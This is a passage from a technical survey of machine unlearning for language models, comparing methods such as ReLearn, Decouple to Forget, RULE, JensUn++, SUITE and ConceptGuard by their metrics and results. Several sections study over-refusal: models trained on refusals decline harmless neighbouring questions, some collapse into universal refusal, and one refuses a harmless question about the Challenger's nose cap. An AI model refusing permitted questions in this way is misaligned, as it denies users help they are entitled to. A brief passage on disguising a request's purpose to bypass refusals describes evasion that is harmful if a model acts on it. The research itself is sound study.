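*ReLearn* uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite each sensitive question in four ways: rewording it, adding a setting, introducing typing errors and changing what it logically asks for. The model then writes a "deliberately vague" answer to each version. For example, if someone asks how fans can contact an invented author, the new answer mentions "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving her email address. A further check looks for answers that still pose a privacy risk, which are then rewritten.

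The method also splits some answers into the beginning and end of a sentence, so that the model learns the new behaviour for more than just questions. Training combines this material with an equal amount of general question-answer data and with a retain set, to which it applies both an ordinary loss and a KL penalty. The objective has no term that directly lowers the probability of the original answer, so the vague answers have to displace it.

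*ReLearn* introduced three measures for this kind of response. Two of them start from the key entities, such as names and places, in the reference answer. If $E_i$ is the share of those entities that also appear in the model's reply to question $i$, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{KFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[E_i<0.3\ \text{ or the reply contradicts the reference}\big]$$

$$\text{KRR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[E_i>0.3\ \text{ and there is no contradiction}\big]$$

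where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The knowledge forgetting rate (KFR) applies to the forget set and the knowledge retention rate (KRR) to the retain set. A separate language model detects contradictions.

The third measure, the linguistic score, combines perplexity with two statistics on the variety of words in a reply. It is included because the forgetting rate does not distinguish a good reply from gibberish. Models trained with gradient ascent reached forgetting rates of up to 1.00, but one of them answered a question about an email address by repeating the word "at" 128 times. This reply scores very well on perplexity alone, since each "at" is easy to predict from the previous ones. The linguistic score for these models was about 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the original model.

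On TOFU, *ReLearn* reports a forgetting rate of 0.85 and a retention rate of 0.89. NPO with a retain loss had a higher forgetting rate (0.95) but a lower retention rate (0.47).

The forgetting rate works well when a method replaces the whole answer, but it can misjudge answers that are only partly replaced. Suppose the key entities in the answer about Brekke's family are "locksmith", "drafts", "chemistry teacher" and "poisonings". The ideal reply keeps three of the four, so its coverage is 0.75 and it counts as a failure to forget. The reply "Her father was a locksmith" keeps one, so its coverage is 0.25 and it counts as a success.

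### Removing individual facts

*Decouple to Forget* tries to remove only the sensitive facts from an answer. It changes the model itself rather than correcting its output, and has four steps.

1. A language model splits the original answer $A$ into atomic facts, each of which makes a single claim. Brekke's answer would yield four: the father's profession, his reading aloud, the mother's profession and her checking of the poisonings.
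2. The method looks for a small set of facts, $F^*$, whose removal stops the disclosure.
3. A language model writes a new answer, $A^+$, from the remaining facts, keeping the style of the original. Further checks reject answers that disclose the sensitive fact or add unsupported claims.
4. Training makes the target model prefer $A^+$ to the original answer.

The second step uses a verifier, $V$, which returns 1 if an answer to question $Q$ discloses nothing sensitive and 0 if it does. The set has to satisfy

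$$V(Q,\,A\setminus F^*)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad V\big(Q,\,A\setminus(F^*\setminus\{f\})\big)=0\ \text{ for every } f\in F^*$$

where $\setminus$ means "without". Removing the whole set stops the disclosure, and putting any one fact back restores it. *Decouple to Forget* calls this the smallest such set, but the condition only guarantees that no fact in it is unnecessary. Suppose an answer says that Brekke's father owned a shop, that the shop sold locks and that it cut keys. Removing his ownership might be enough. Removing both the locks and the keys also satisfies the condition, although it deletes two facts instead of one.

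The published prompts use a simpler procedure. GPT-4o identifies what the question asks for, splits the answer into short phrases and marks the phrases that answer the question. For questions about how or why something happened, it must also mark the explanation. In the answer about how Brekke's family shaped her novels, this would probably remove the mentions of the drafts and the poisonings as well as the locksmith. Similarly, in one printed example, an answer about the political and educational insights an author gained from her parents becomes a statement that her family "provides general support".

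For the fourth step, the preference loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\log p_\theta(A^+\mid Q,\tilde M)-\log p_\theta(A^-\mid Q,M)\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $A^-$ is normally the original answer, $M$ is the full list of facts and $\tilde M$ is the list without the sensitive ones. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers are equally likely, and about 0.05 if the edited one is 20 times as likely. Training gives extra weight to the words that differ between the answers, and adds a KL penalty and an ordinary loss on the retain set. In this formula the model sees a list of facts beside the question. A real user supplies no such list, so the preference must carry over to the question alone.

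### Results against *ReLearn* and DPO

*Decouple to Forget* tested Llama-2-7B on KnowUnDo's privacy questions and on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors. Each cell gives the forgetting rate, the retention rate and the overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) with the correct answers to retain questions:

| Method | TOFU | KnowUnDo |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.66, 0.70 |
| *ReLearn* | 0.92, 0.82, 0.47 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.65 |
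| *Decouple to Forget* | 0.89, 0.92, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.78 |

The new method's large advantage in keeping the original wording on TOFU depends on how well the researchers reproduced the older method. *ReLearn* reports an overlap of 0.91 with the same model and task, and the two papers list the same learning rate and number of training passes. If 0.91 is right, the older method keeps more of the wording than the new one. The two papers' figures are much closer on KnowUnDo, at 0.65 and 0.68. Two other methods also kept more of the wording there, at 0.88 and 0.89, but they forgot less.

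Three people then rated replies to 100 TOFU questions, half of them sensitive, on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Method | Forgetting | Relevance, sensitive questions | Retention quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.10 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| *ReLearn* | 2.67 | 2.90 | 2.07 |
| *Decouple to Forget* | 2.56 | 2.86 | 2.76 |

The raters slightly preferred the older method's vague answers to sensitive questions, on both forgetting and relevance, although selective editing should help most with these answers. With 50 sensitive questions, such small differences may be due to chance. Selective editing was clearly better only on the retain questions, whose answers it does not edit.

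Ordinary retain data was important for both groups of questions. Removing the KL penalty on the retain set lowered the overlap on retain questions from 0.83 to 0.57 and GPT-4o's fluency rating for replies to sensitive questions from 4.93 to 2.23 out of 5.

A simpler alternative is to replace the sensitive words with "[REDACTED]" and train the model to prefer that version. This gave a forgetting rate of 0.81 and a retention rate of 0.86, both somewhat below the full method's rates. Writing a natural sentence that omits the sensitive words therefore seems to help.

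### Imperfect fact labels

The method depends on labels that mark which words in an answer are sensitive, so the researchers tested the effect of wrong labels. Extending each label by five tokens raised the forgetting rate from 0.89 to 0.93, but lowered the relevance of replies to sensitive questions from 4.20 to 3.63 out of 5. The model removed more than it needed to. Reversing 20% of the verifier's decisions at random lowered the forgetting rate to 0.80 and barely affected retention.

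In the most severe test, the researchers moved the labels to harmless words, and the forgetting rate was still 0.78. They take the drop as evidence that labels must be roughly correct, but a rate of 0.78 is harder to explain if forgetting depends on finding the right fact. Without the preference loss, the published objective has no term for the sensitive questions, yet the rate was still 0.70, compared with 0.02 for the original model. Either that version was still trained on those questions in some other way, or much of the measured forgetting comes from something other than selective editing.

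### Facts in the question and facts in the answer

*Decouple to Forget* does not count a fact as sensitive if the question already contains it, on the grounds that the fact came from the user and not from the model's memory. Under this rule, annotators marked 1,739 sensitive passages in 400 TOFU answers, or more than four per answer.

The exemption is sensible for a user who already knows that Brekke's father was a locksmith, but a user who is only guessing could ask about one profession after another until an answer confirms one.

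The printed examples do not always follow the rule. One question asks how an author's identity as a member of the LGBTQ+ community influenced her work. The edited answer calls her "an individual (details not provided)", which removes information the user had supplied. Another question asks why a particular street address matters to an author, and the original answer is that she lives there and draws inspiration from it. The edited answer omits the address, which was in the question, but still reveals much of what the original answer added by calling the place a private residence that inspires her work.

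### Using a forgotten fact from the prompt

A model should still be able to use a forgotten fact when a user supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this. For instance, a company might have to remove a copyrighted chapter from a model, while a customer who owns the book still wants a summary of it.

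The study tested six unlearning methods on two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using the TOFU task of forgetting 10 authors. The models received each sensitive question alone, then again with the correct answer in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each reply was correct, and it agreed with a human on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

All six methods made the models worse at using the answer supplied in the prompt. In one case, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi, but a model trained with NPO replied that she grew up in Tokyo. RMU often produced gibberish. This is probably because unlearning also suppresses the forgotten words when they come from the user.

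Peng and colleagues add a third term to the objective, beside the forget and retain losses. For each sensitive question $q$ and a context $c$ that contains its answer, they minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{context}}=\mathbb E_{(q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta_0$ again stands for the original parameters. This is the KL penalty from ordinary retain training, applied to examples built from the forget set. The model learns that "locksmith" should be unlikely after the question alone and likely after the question with the fact beside it.

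The table shows the share of correct answers without and with the new term. A lower share is better when the model answers from memory, and a higher share is better when it answers from information in the prompt.

| Model and method | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.98 |
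| Qwen, NPO | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.97, 0.98 |

UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted token probabilities instead of directly penalising the original answer. It damaged the model's use of context the least, but it also made the model forget the least.

The term restored nearly all of the lost ability, and average utility hardly changed. But it weakened NPO's forgetting by 0.06 on both models, the most that Peng and colleagues allowed when they chose the term's weight. They acknowledge that there can be a trade-off.

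The main test is also fairly easy, because the model can copy the reference answer word for word from the prompt. When the answer was hidden in a longer paragraph with irrelevant or invented details, Gemma scored 0.85 for NPO and 0.61 for RMU with the new term, compared with 0.75 and 0.01 without it.

Peng and colleagues limit their proposal to protected but harmless material. A developer might well want the model to remain unable to help with instructions for making a weapon, even when a user pastes them in.

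### Who decides what is sensitive

In KnowUnDo, a model should keep an author's name, birth details and awards. A chart in *Decouple to Forget* lists names, birth dates and awards among the facts that its TOFU model successfully forgot, and genre and location among those it kept. The same award could therefore count as public in one experiment and private in the other. Either choice is defensible, but a high score shows only that a model follows the policy chosen for that experiment.

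When the researchers repeated the labelling with GPT-4.1-mini, it reproduced 93.6% of the sensitive passages. This shows that two models from the same company apply the instructions similarly, but it is weak evidence of what the person concerned would want removed. *To Forget or Not?* acknowledges that its legal division covers only a few laws and leaves out some categories.

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues) uses the training data to decide what the model should forget. If a fact appears in both the forget and retain documents, the model should keep it, because a model trained only on the retain documents would also learn it. This avoids judgements about sensitivity, but it may not satisfy a privacy request. If one retained interview mentioned the locksmith's shop, Brekke's request to forget her father's profession would fail.

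### What the remaining facts reveal

A partial answer can reveal some of what it leaves out. In one training example from *Decouple to Forget*, the original answer is that an author's father is a civil engineer, and the edited answer is that he "works in a technical field". Suppose there are 100 equally likely professions and ten of them are technical. The edited answer raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 10%. It reveals $\log_2(100/10)\approx3.3$ bits, half of the $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits needed to identify the profession.

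*Decouple to Forget* proves that its training reduces an upper bound on leakage, but the proof assumes that the edited answer does not depend on the sensitive fact once the question is known. An edited answer such as "works in a technical field" clearly does depend on it. The paper's estimates suggest a trade-off. On sensitive questions, its model's replies carried more harmless information than *ReLearn*'s (0.76 compared with 0.49) but also more sensitive information (0.18 compared with 0.11).

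Vague answers can also hint at the sensitive information. One training answer in *ReLearn* replaces an author's email address with "a standard address format associated with her name". The address was her first and last name at a mail provider, so a reader could guess most of it.

The researchers also tested 80 conversations that revealed related clues over several turns, and the forgetting rate barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95. This is good evidence that additional clues do not lead the model to state the fact. A user who combines several partial answers might still work out the fact.

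### Vague answers and automated judges

Automated scoring gives vague answers considerable credit. *Decouple to Forget* includes the edited answer "One of her most popular books is a well-known title in the genre", which is fluent and discloses no title but is no more useful than a refusal. Another of its edited answers, "The author's full name is a private individual", does not make sense.

Under its instructions, GPT-4o should not lower an answer's relevance score just because the sensitive fact is missing, and should give refusals and generic non-answers a low score. This is reasonable for an answer that keeps useful facts, but a sentence that repeats the question and adds a general phrase may also score higher than an honest "I don't know". GPT-4o gave the new method's replies to sensitive questions 4.20 out of 5 for relevance and those of *ReLearn* 3.63, while the human raters scored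 *ReLearn* slightly higher.

A second automated judge, a small Qwen model, gave a forgetting rate of 0.88, almost the same as the original 0.89. But it counts refusals, generic replies and clearly different facts as successes, so the similar rate supports only the claim that the model rarely leaks sensitive information. A more direct test of selective unlearning would count the harmless facts each reply keeps. For the question about Brekke's family, a refusal and a fluent sentence about her parents' general influence would both score zero out of three.

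## 2025 to 2026: teaching and testing where refusal should stop

A refusal is usually the best reply when nothing in a sensitive answer is worth keeping. But the experiments with "I don't know" showed that training on refusals can also make a model decline harmless questions on the same subject. Starting in 2025, researchers wrote retain questions specifically to teach models where to stop refusing, and counted the unnecessary refusals that remained.

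### Rewards on both sides of a boundary

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, treat unlearning as learning which questions to refuse. Their method is unrelated to Reisizadeh and colleagues' method of the same name. It first fine-tunes the model to refuse questions about a person it should forget, such as Stephen King. The original model almost never refuses these questions, so without this stage a reward for refusing would have nothing to reinforce. However, the fine-tuned model also tends to refuse similar questions about other people.

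The second stage corrects this with boundary questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each question about King so that it asks about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling, and keeps the rest of the question much the same. The results are both domain neighbours and sentence-form neighbours of the sensitive questions. The model then generates responses to both groups, and reinforcement learning strengthens those with a high reward:

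$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ is a refusal}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ names the person}] & \text{if } x \text{ is sensitive}\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ is not a refusal}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\text{ROUGE-L}(y,y_0)>\tau] & \text{if } x \text{ is a boundary question}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_0$ is the original model's answer and $\tau$ is a threshold for how much of its wording the new answer must share. A refusal that mentions King earns 1, as does an answer about Rowling that is close enough to the original. The intermediate rewards make less sense. "Stephen King was born in Portland" earns 0.5 because it names him, the same as a refusal that doesn't name him. An invented answer about Rowling also earns 0.5.

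The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. The first and last columns measure overlap with the correct answers, which should be low in the first and high in the last. The middle column is an automated rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies to sensitive questions are. GRPO and Reinforce++ are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

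| Method | Sensitive questions | Quality of replies | Neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |
| RULE with GRPO, unrelated questions instead of boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

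RULE forgot far more than the older methods, and it needed only 12% of the forget data and 8% as much retain data. But it scored slightly lower on neighbour questions than every older method in the comparison. Its headline improvements in forgetting and reply quality come from different versions of the method. The version that forgot the most lost 23 points on neighbour questions.

The last row is the best evidence for boundary questions. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced these questions with material about unrelated people, the model lost most of its ability to answer neighbour questions. They describe this as a collapse into universal refusal. But fluent refusals would probably have received a higher rating than 25.4, so the replies may have deteriorated in other ways too.

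Some boundary questions remain difficult throughout the second stage. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO trains a model by comparing several responses to the same question, so the model learns little once all of them earn about the same reward. Easy questions soon reach that point but still take up computation. They therefore store the low-reward responses from early training and train on them again later.

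On MUSE Books, where the model must forget the Harry Potter novels, this raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2. On RWKU the score rose only from 73.7 to 74.1, while the rating for replies to sensitive questions fell from 89.1 to 82.1. Training took 5% to 11% longer. Storing responses at random gave results similar to the original method's, so the benefit seems to come from the difficult questions.

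Replacing the name in a question teaches the model to tell one person from another, which suits a benchmark where it must forget everything about someone. If the model only has to forget what Oda Brekke's father did, the same procedure would produce questions about other novelists' fathers, which would not teach it that it may still say where Brekke was born.

### Counting refusals after JensUn

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, measured over-refusal directly. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer sensitive questions with "No idea" and to keep its original behaviour on retain questions. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

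$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

For a sensitive question, $P$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ puts all its probability on the next token of the refusal. For a retain question, $Q$ is the original model's distribution.

Using JSD instead of KL divergence makes the first training steps smaller. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the desired refusal token. The gradient of the forget loss, taken with respect to the scores that the model converts into probabilities, has size $2(1-q)$ with KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JSD. If $q$ is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. At the start, the model is still identical to the original, so the retain loss has no gradient and would not counteract the large KL step.

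Singh and colleagues tested the method on LPF, their dataset of 100 sensitive and 500 retain questions about five fairly obscure historical topics. They count a fact as known if the model gives it in response to any rewording of the question. By this measure, JensUn reduced the share of facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew from 76% to zero. The model's accuracy on retain questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. When they used KL divergence instead, the model still knew 1% of the facts and its retain accuracy fell to 51.3%.

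To check for over-refusal, they took 400 retain questions and asked each one in its original form and in nine rewordings, which gave 4,000 replies. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared. However, 3.4% of the replies were some kind of refusal, and another 0.8% repeated words from the refusal, for a total of 4.2%. The rate varied greatly by topic:

| Retain questions related to | Refusals and repeated refusal words |
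|---|---|
| Space missions | 0.5% |
| Eruptions and earthquakes | 0.9% |
| The Salem witch trials | 2.8% |
| The Cod Wars, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland | 9.0% |

Questions about the Cod Wars were therefore 18 times as likely to get such a reply as questions about space missions. The paper gives no rate for questions related to the fifth topic, the Battle of Talas. Refusals also depended on the wording. The model did not refuse any version of 88.2% of the questions, but it refused at least one version of the remaining 47 or so.

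All 400 questions came from the retain data used in training, although their wording in the test was new. The model had already practiced answering them, so it would probably refuse more questions about related facts outside the retain set. Singh and colleagues held out another 100 retain questions for their accuracy test but did not count refusals on those.

### SUITE's questions about the Challenger disaster

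Peleg and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on JensUn, built a benchmark called SUITE that separates training questions from test questions and covers many kinds of neighbour. It has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For the last two, the model should forget sensitive details about a person but keep the rest.

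Each topic has 25 facts, and three kinds of question ask for each fact:

- **Direct questions** name the topic, for example by asking how long after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- **Reverse questions** state the fact and ask for the topic, for example by asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- **Indirect questions** leave out the topic's name, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

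The training data contains only direct and reverse questions, so the indirect ones test whether forgetting extends to a new kind of question. Every question has ten rewordings and five fill-in-the-blank versions, and different language models wrote the versions for training and for testing. As in LPF, a fact counts as not forgotten if the model discloses the answer to any version of the question.

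The retain questions differ in what they share with the forget topic:

| Kind | What it shares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, tier 0 | The same person or thing | The year in which the space shuttle Challenger first flew |
| Semantic, tiers 1 to 15 | A related subject, less closely in each tier | The shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions |
| Syntactic | The form of the question | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish a race |
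| Lexical | A word | The depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific |
| General knowledge | Nothing in particular | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

Training uses half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10, half of the syntactic and lexical questions, and a third of the general ones. The test uses the remaining questions and all of tiers 11 to 15. Earlier neighbour sets covered some of these kinds of questions, but SUITE covers all of them for the same forget topic and adds a graded scale of distance.

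### JensUn++

Models trained with JensUn often failed to stop after refusing. After JensUn removed all four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 77% of the model's replies to sensitive questions were gibberish, such as the word "No" repeated many times. Peleg and colleagues' revised method, JensUn++, produced no gibberish in the same test.

The new version takes its refusal from the model's own replies to unanswerable questions, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day. For Llama, the refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Half of the training examples give the refusal immediately after the question, and the rest give part of the original answer first so that the model learns to switch to the refusal. Without the second kind of example, the model still disclosed 48% of the Challenger facts, even though the training loss was almost zero.

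JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss so that neither loss dominates training. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, the total is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_f\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon}\,\mathcal L_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal L_r$$

where $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ are fixed weights and $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero.

Finally, the training method pairs each retain question with a sensitive question in the same format. Pairing also helped the older methods, mainly by improving forgetting. Without it, the share of facts that remained after unlearning with gradient difference rose from 4% to 40%, while the retain score changed by only one point. This agrees with Bushipaka and colleagues' results on related pairs.

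### The older data compared with SUITE

To find out how much the data matters, Peleg and colleagues made a smaller dataset on the Challenger disaster that follows the design of LPF. Its forget questions are all direct, and its retain questions come from tiers 1 to 5. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each dataset and used SUITE to test all the resulting models. In each cell below, the first percentage is for training on the LPF-style dataset and the second is for training on SUITE. The forget columns show the share of facts that the model can still produce.

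| Method | Forget: direct | Forget: direct or indirect | Forget: reverse | Forget: any question | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0, 4 | 12, 4 | 8, 0 | 16, 4 | 23.8, 45.2 |
| RMU | 4, 8 | 80, 68 | 100, 96 | 100, 100 | 46.9, 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 47.1, 50.5 |

RMU would have passed a test with only direct questions, yet the model could still give every fact in response to some other question. Another experiment suggests that this is because the model had learned to react to the capitalised word "Challenger", which reverse and indirect questions leave out. After training with RMU on the older data, the model produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions that contained the word, but gave normal-looking answers when the researchers wrote it as "challenger". Training on SUITE did not solve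 the problem.

Gradient difference improves most with the new data, its retain score almost doubling, but the data probably accounts for only part of the improvement. On SUITE, the method also trained with a tenth of the learning rate and gave the retain loss twice as much weight relative to the forget loss. Both changes should preserve more knowledge.

The results for NPO, whose learning rate hardly changed, were more mixed. The share of facts left in the model fell from 96% to 12%, mostly because the model had now trained on reverse questions. But the retain score also fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.8, even though the retain loss had three times as much weight. Peleg and colleagues report that SUITE improves both forgetting and retention for every method except RMU, but for NPO only forgetting improved.

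### Low scores on the closest questions

The choice of data mattered most for tier 0, the questions about the shuttle itself. The original model answered 11 of the 25 test questions correctly. After training on the older data, which has no such questions, the gradient difference, RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ models answered none correctly. The JensUn++ model responded to a question about the Challenger's first flight that it could not verify this information, although the original model had correctly answered 1983. After training on SUITE, the JensUn++ model answered nine correctly.

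The gap was larger for most methods when they removed the four topics one after another. The table gives tier 0 accuracy, averaged over three topics because the Salem witch trials have no tier 0:

| Model | Original | Gradient difference | JensUn | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% | 38.7% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0% | 18.7% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

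JensUn++ lost 2.7 to 9.4 points on these questions but only one to three points across all retain questions, so an overall retain score would hide much of the loss. JensUn++ did worse when Ministral was trained to forget all four topics at once. Its tier 0 accuracy fell to 22.7%, below the scores of JensUn and NPO.

Even these figures can miss over-refusal, because they count only correct answers. The original Llama got more than half of the tier 0 questions wrong, so the unlearned model could refuse all of those without lowering its score. In one printed example, when asked what material covered the orbiter's nose cap, the original model answered incorrectly and JensUn++ refused, so both scored zero. Refusing may be better than answering incorrectly, but this is still a new refusal of a harmless question. A separate count of refusals, like the one for JensUn, would have included it.

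### Does the retain set define what the model forgets?

The Challenger results are Peleg and colleagues' main evidence that the retain set determines what a model actually forgets. When the retain set had no questions about the shuttle, JensUn++ treated the shuttle and the disaster as one subject. Adding such questions let it mostly separate the two.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the retain set, because SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget data. The researchers removed other parts of the retain data one at a time, but not tier 0. Leaving out the syntactic questions had the largest effect, lowering the overall retain score from 50.5 to 48.5. Leaving out the lexical questions lowered it to 49.5, but the score on lexical questions rose from 62 to 68. The paper calls lexical training questions essential, but this result suggests otherwise. The paper's explanation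 is that tier 0 questions already use the word "Challenger" in harmless contexts. The model forgot every target fact in all these experiments.

The retain set influences how far the forgetting spreads, but so does the unlearning method. In the four-topic test with Llama, methods trained on the same SUITE data scored from 17% to 39% on tier 0.

The claim is more convincing as a point about definitions. The instruction "Forget the Challenger disaster" leaves unclear whether the material on the shuttle's nose cap is part of the disaster. A developer who puts a question about that material in the retain set has decided that it is not. A tester can call a refusal to answer the question an error only after the developer has made that decision.

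### The same concept with a harmful or harmless purpose

In SUITE, the facts to forget differ from the facts to keep. *ConceptGuard* examines pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in purpose. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals user data, and the harmless one is about how to protect such data on a network. In another, the harmful request is to create fake news, and the harmless one is to explain how to identify it.

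The harmful requests come from a public dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers. GPT-5 labelled each request with a dual-use concept (one with both harmful and harmless uses) and excluded subjects such as bioterrorism, where even basic information could be dangerous. Two annotators then merged similar labels and discarded unclear cases, which reduced 6,732 requests to 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. The largest groups are cybersecurity with 302 pairs, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information) with 219, and disinformation with 103.

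The harmless items in this retain set are new questions on the same concepts, not benign responses to the harmful requests, so they don't show the model how to reply to a request for a script that steals data.

A judge model, GPT-5.4, rates replies to harmful requests for harmfulness and replies to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. For a concept $c$, the separation score is

$$\mathrm{Sep}(c)=\mathrm{Help}_c-\mathrm{Harm}_c$$

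The overall score averages this over the concepts, weighting each concept by its number of questions. A model that refuses everything scores near zero, as it does on Jeung and colleagues' separability score.

The experiment first fine-tunes each model on both halves of the dataset to teach it the harmful answers, then applies an unlearning method with the harmless half as retain data. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not compare the model with its original version. The two reference models start from the original model and are not trained on the harmful answers. The retain-only reference is trained on just the harmless pairs, while the safety-trained reference is also trained on every harmful request paired with a brief refusal. These refusals are the benign responses to sensitive questions that the retain set lacks.

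Each cell gives helpfulness, harmfulness and separation:

| Model | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33, 0.11, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.08, 0.18 |
| After learning both halves | 0.52, 0.65, −0.13 | 0.59, 0.65, −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.08, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.08, 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.48, 0.23, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.27, 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.48, 0.22, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.21, 0.31 |
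| UNDIAL | 0.21, 0.19, 0.02 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.24 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.64, 0.08, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.05, 0.62 |
| Safety-trained reference | 0.42, 0.08, 0.34 | 0.48, 0.05, 0.43 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful behaviour but also most of the helpful behaviour. SimNPO and RMU kept more of both. The best unlearned model had about half the separation of the retain-only reference. RMU achieved greater separation on larger Qwen models, reaching 0.53 with 32 billion parameters, although the original model's separation also rose with size, from 0.22 to 0.38.

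*ConceptGuard* notes that the safety-trained reference beats every unlearning method in this table, but cautions that the extra refusals make the comparison unequal. The different starting points may matter more, because the unlearned models had to lose harmful answers they had just memorised, which neither reference had learned.

Comparing the two references is more informative because they differ only in the added refusals. The refusals did not reduce harmfulness on either model, but they lowered helpfulness from 0.64 to 0.42 on Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.48 on Llama. The helpfulness score does not count refusals directly, though *ConceptGuard* also suggests there may be some over-refusal. On this evidence, benign responses to harmful requests can reduce helpfulness even when the training data contains an equal number of closely related harmless questions. More varied refusals, or some of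 the partial answers from the previous section, might reduce helpfulness less.

The helpfulness scores also have problems. The original Llama scored only 0.26, which is surprisingly low for questions such as how to protect data. Training on the dataset's answers more than doubled the score, so the judge may partly be rewarding the style of those answers. The test questions were generated from the training answers, which favours models that memorised them. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, a model might learn to tell them apart by style rather than purpose.

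The choice of model affected which concepts were separated well more than the choice of method did. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods with Qwen-2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four with Llama. Developers cannot assume that a method that worked for one concept and model will work for another.

### Unlearning or refusal training?

*ConceptGuard* argues that unlearning for safety should remove the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones. Filtering the whole concept out of the training data would remove both, and adversarial prompts can bypass ordinary refusal training. On this view, changing a model's behaviour according to the user's purpose counts as unlearning. This is plausible when the harmful answer contains details that harmless answers do not need. For example, a model could lose the code for stealing passwords and still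 explain why people should install security updates.

The opposing view is that such a model has learned when to refuse. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that approximate retraining without the forget set. Much of the knowledge in these pairs has both harmful and benign uses. A model that can explain what makes fake news convincing can presumably write it. Training can change how the model responds to a request's apparent purpose, but a user can disguise the real one, for instance by claiming to need a fake article for a media-literacy class. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe their goal as a refusal policy, with the probability of refusing a sensitive question approaching 1, and still call it unlearning.

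The separation score measures only behaviour, so it cannot show whether the harmful ability is gone. Even for the retain-only reference, some of the high score probably comes from refusal training. That reference started from a model trained to follow instructions, whose harmfulness was only 0.08 to 0.11, and it presumably kept that model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *ConceptGuard* leaves open whether the ability is gone, and calls unlearning "a candidate, not a settled solution".

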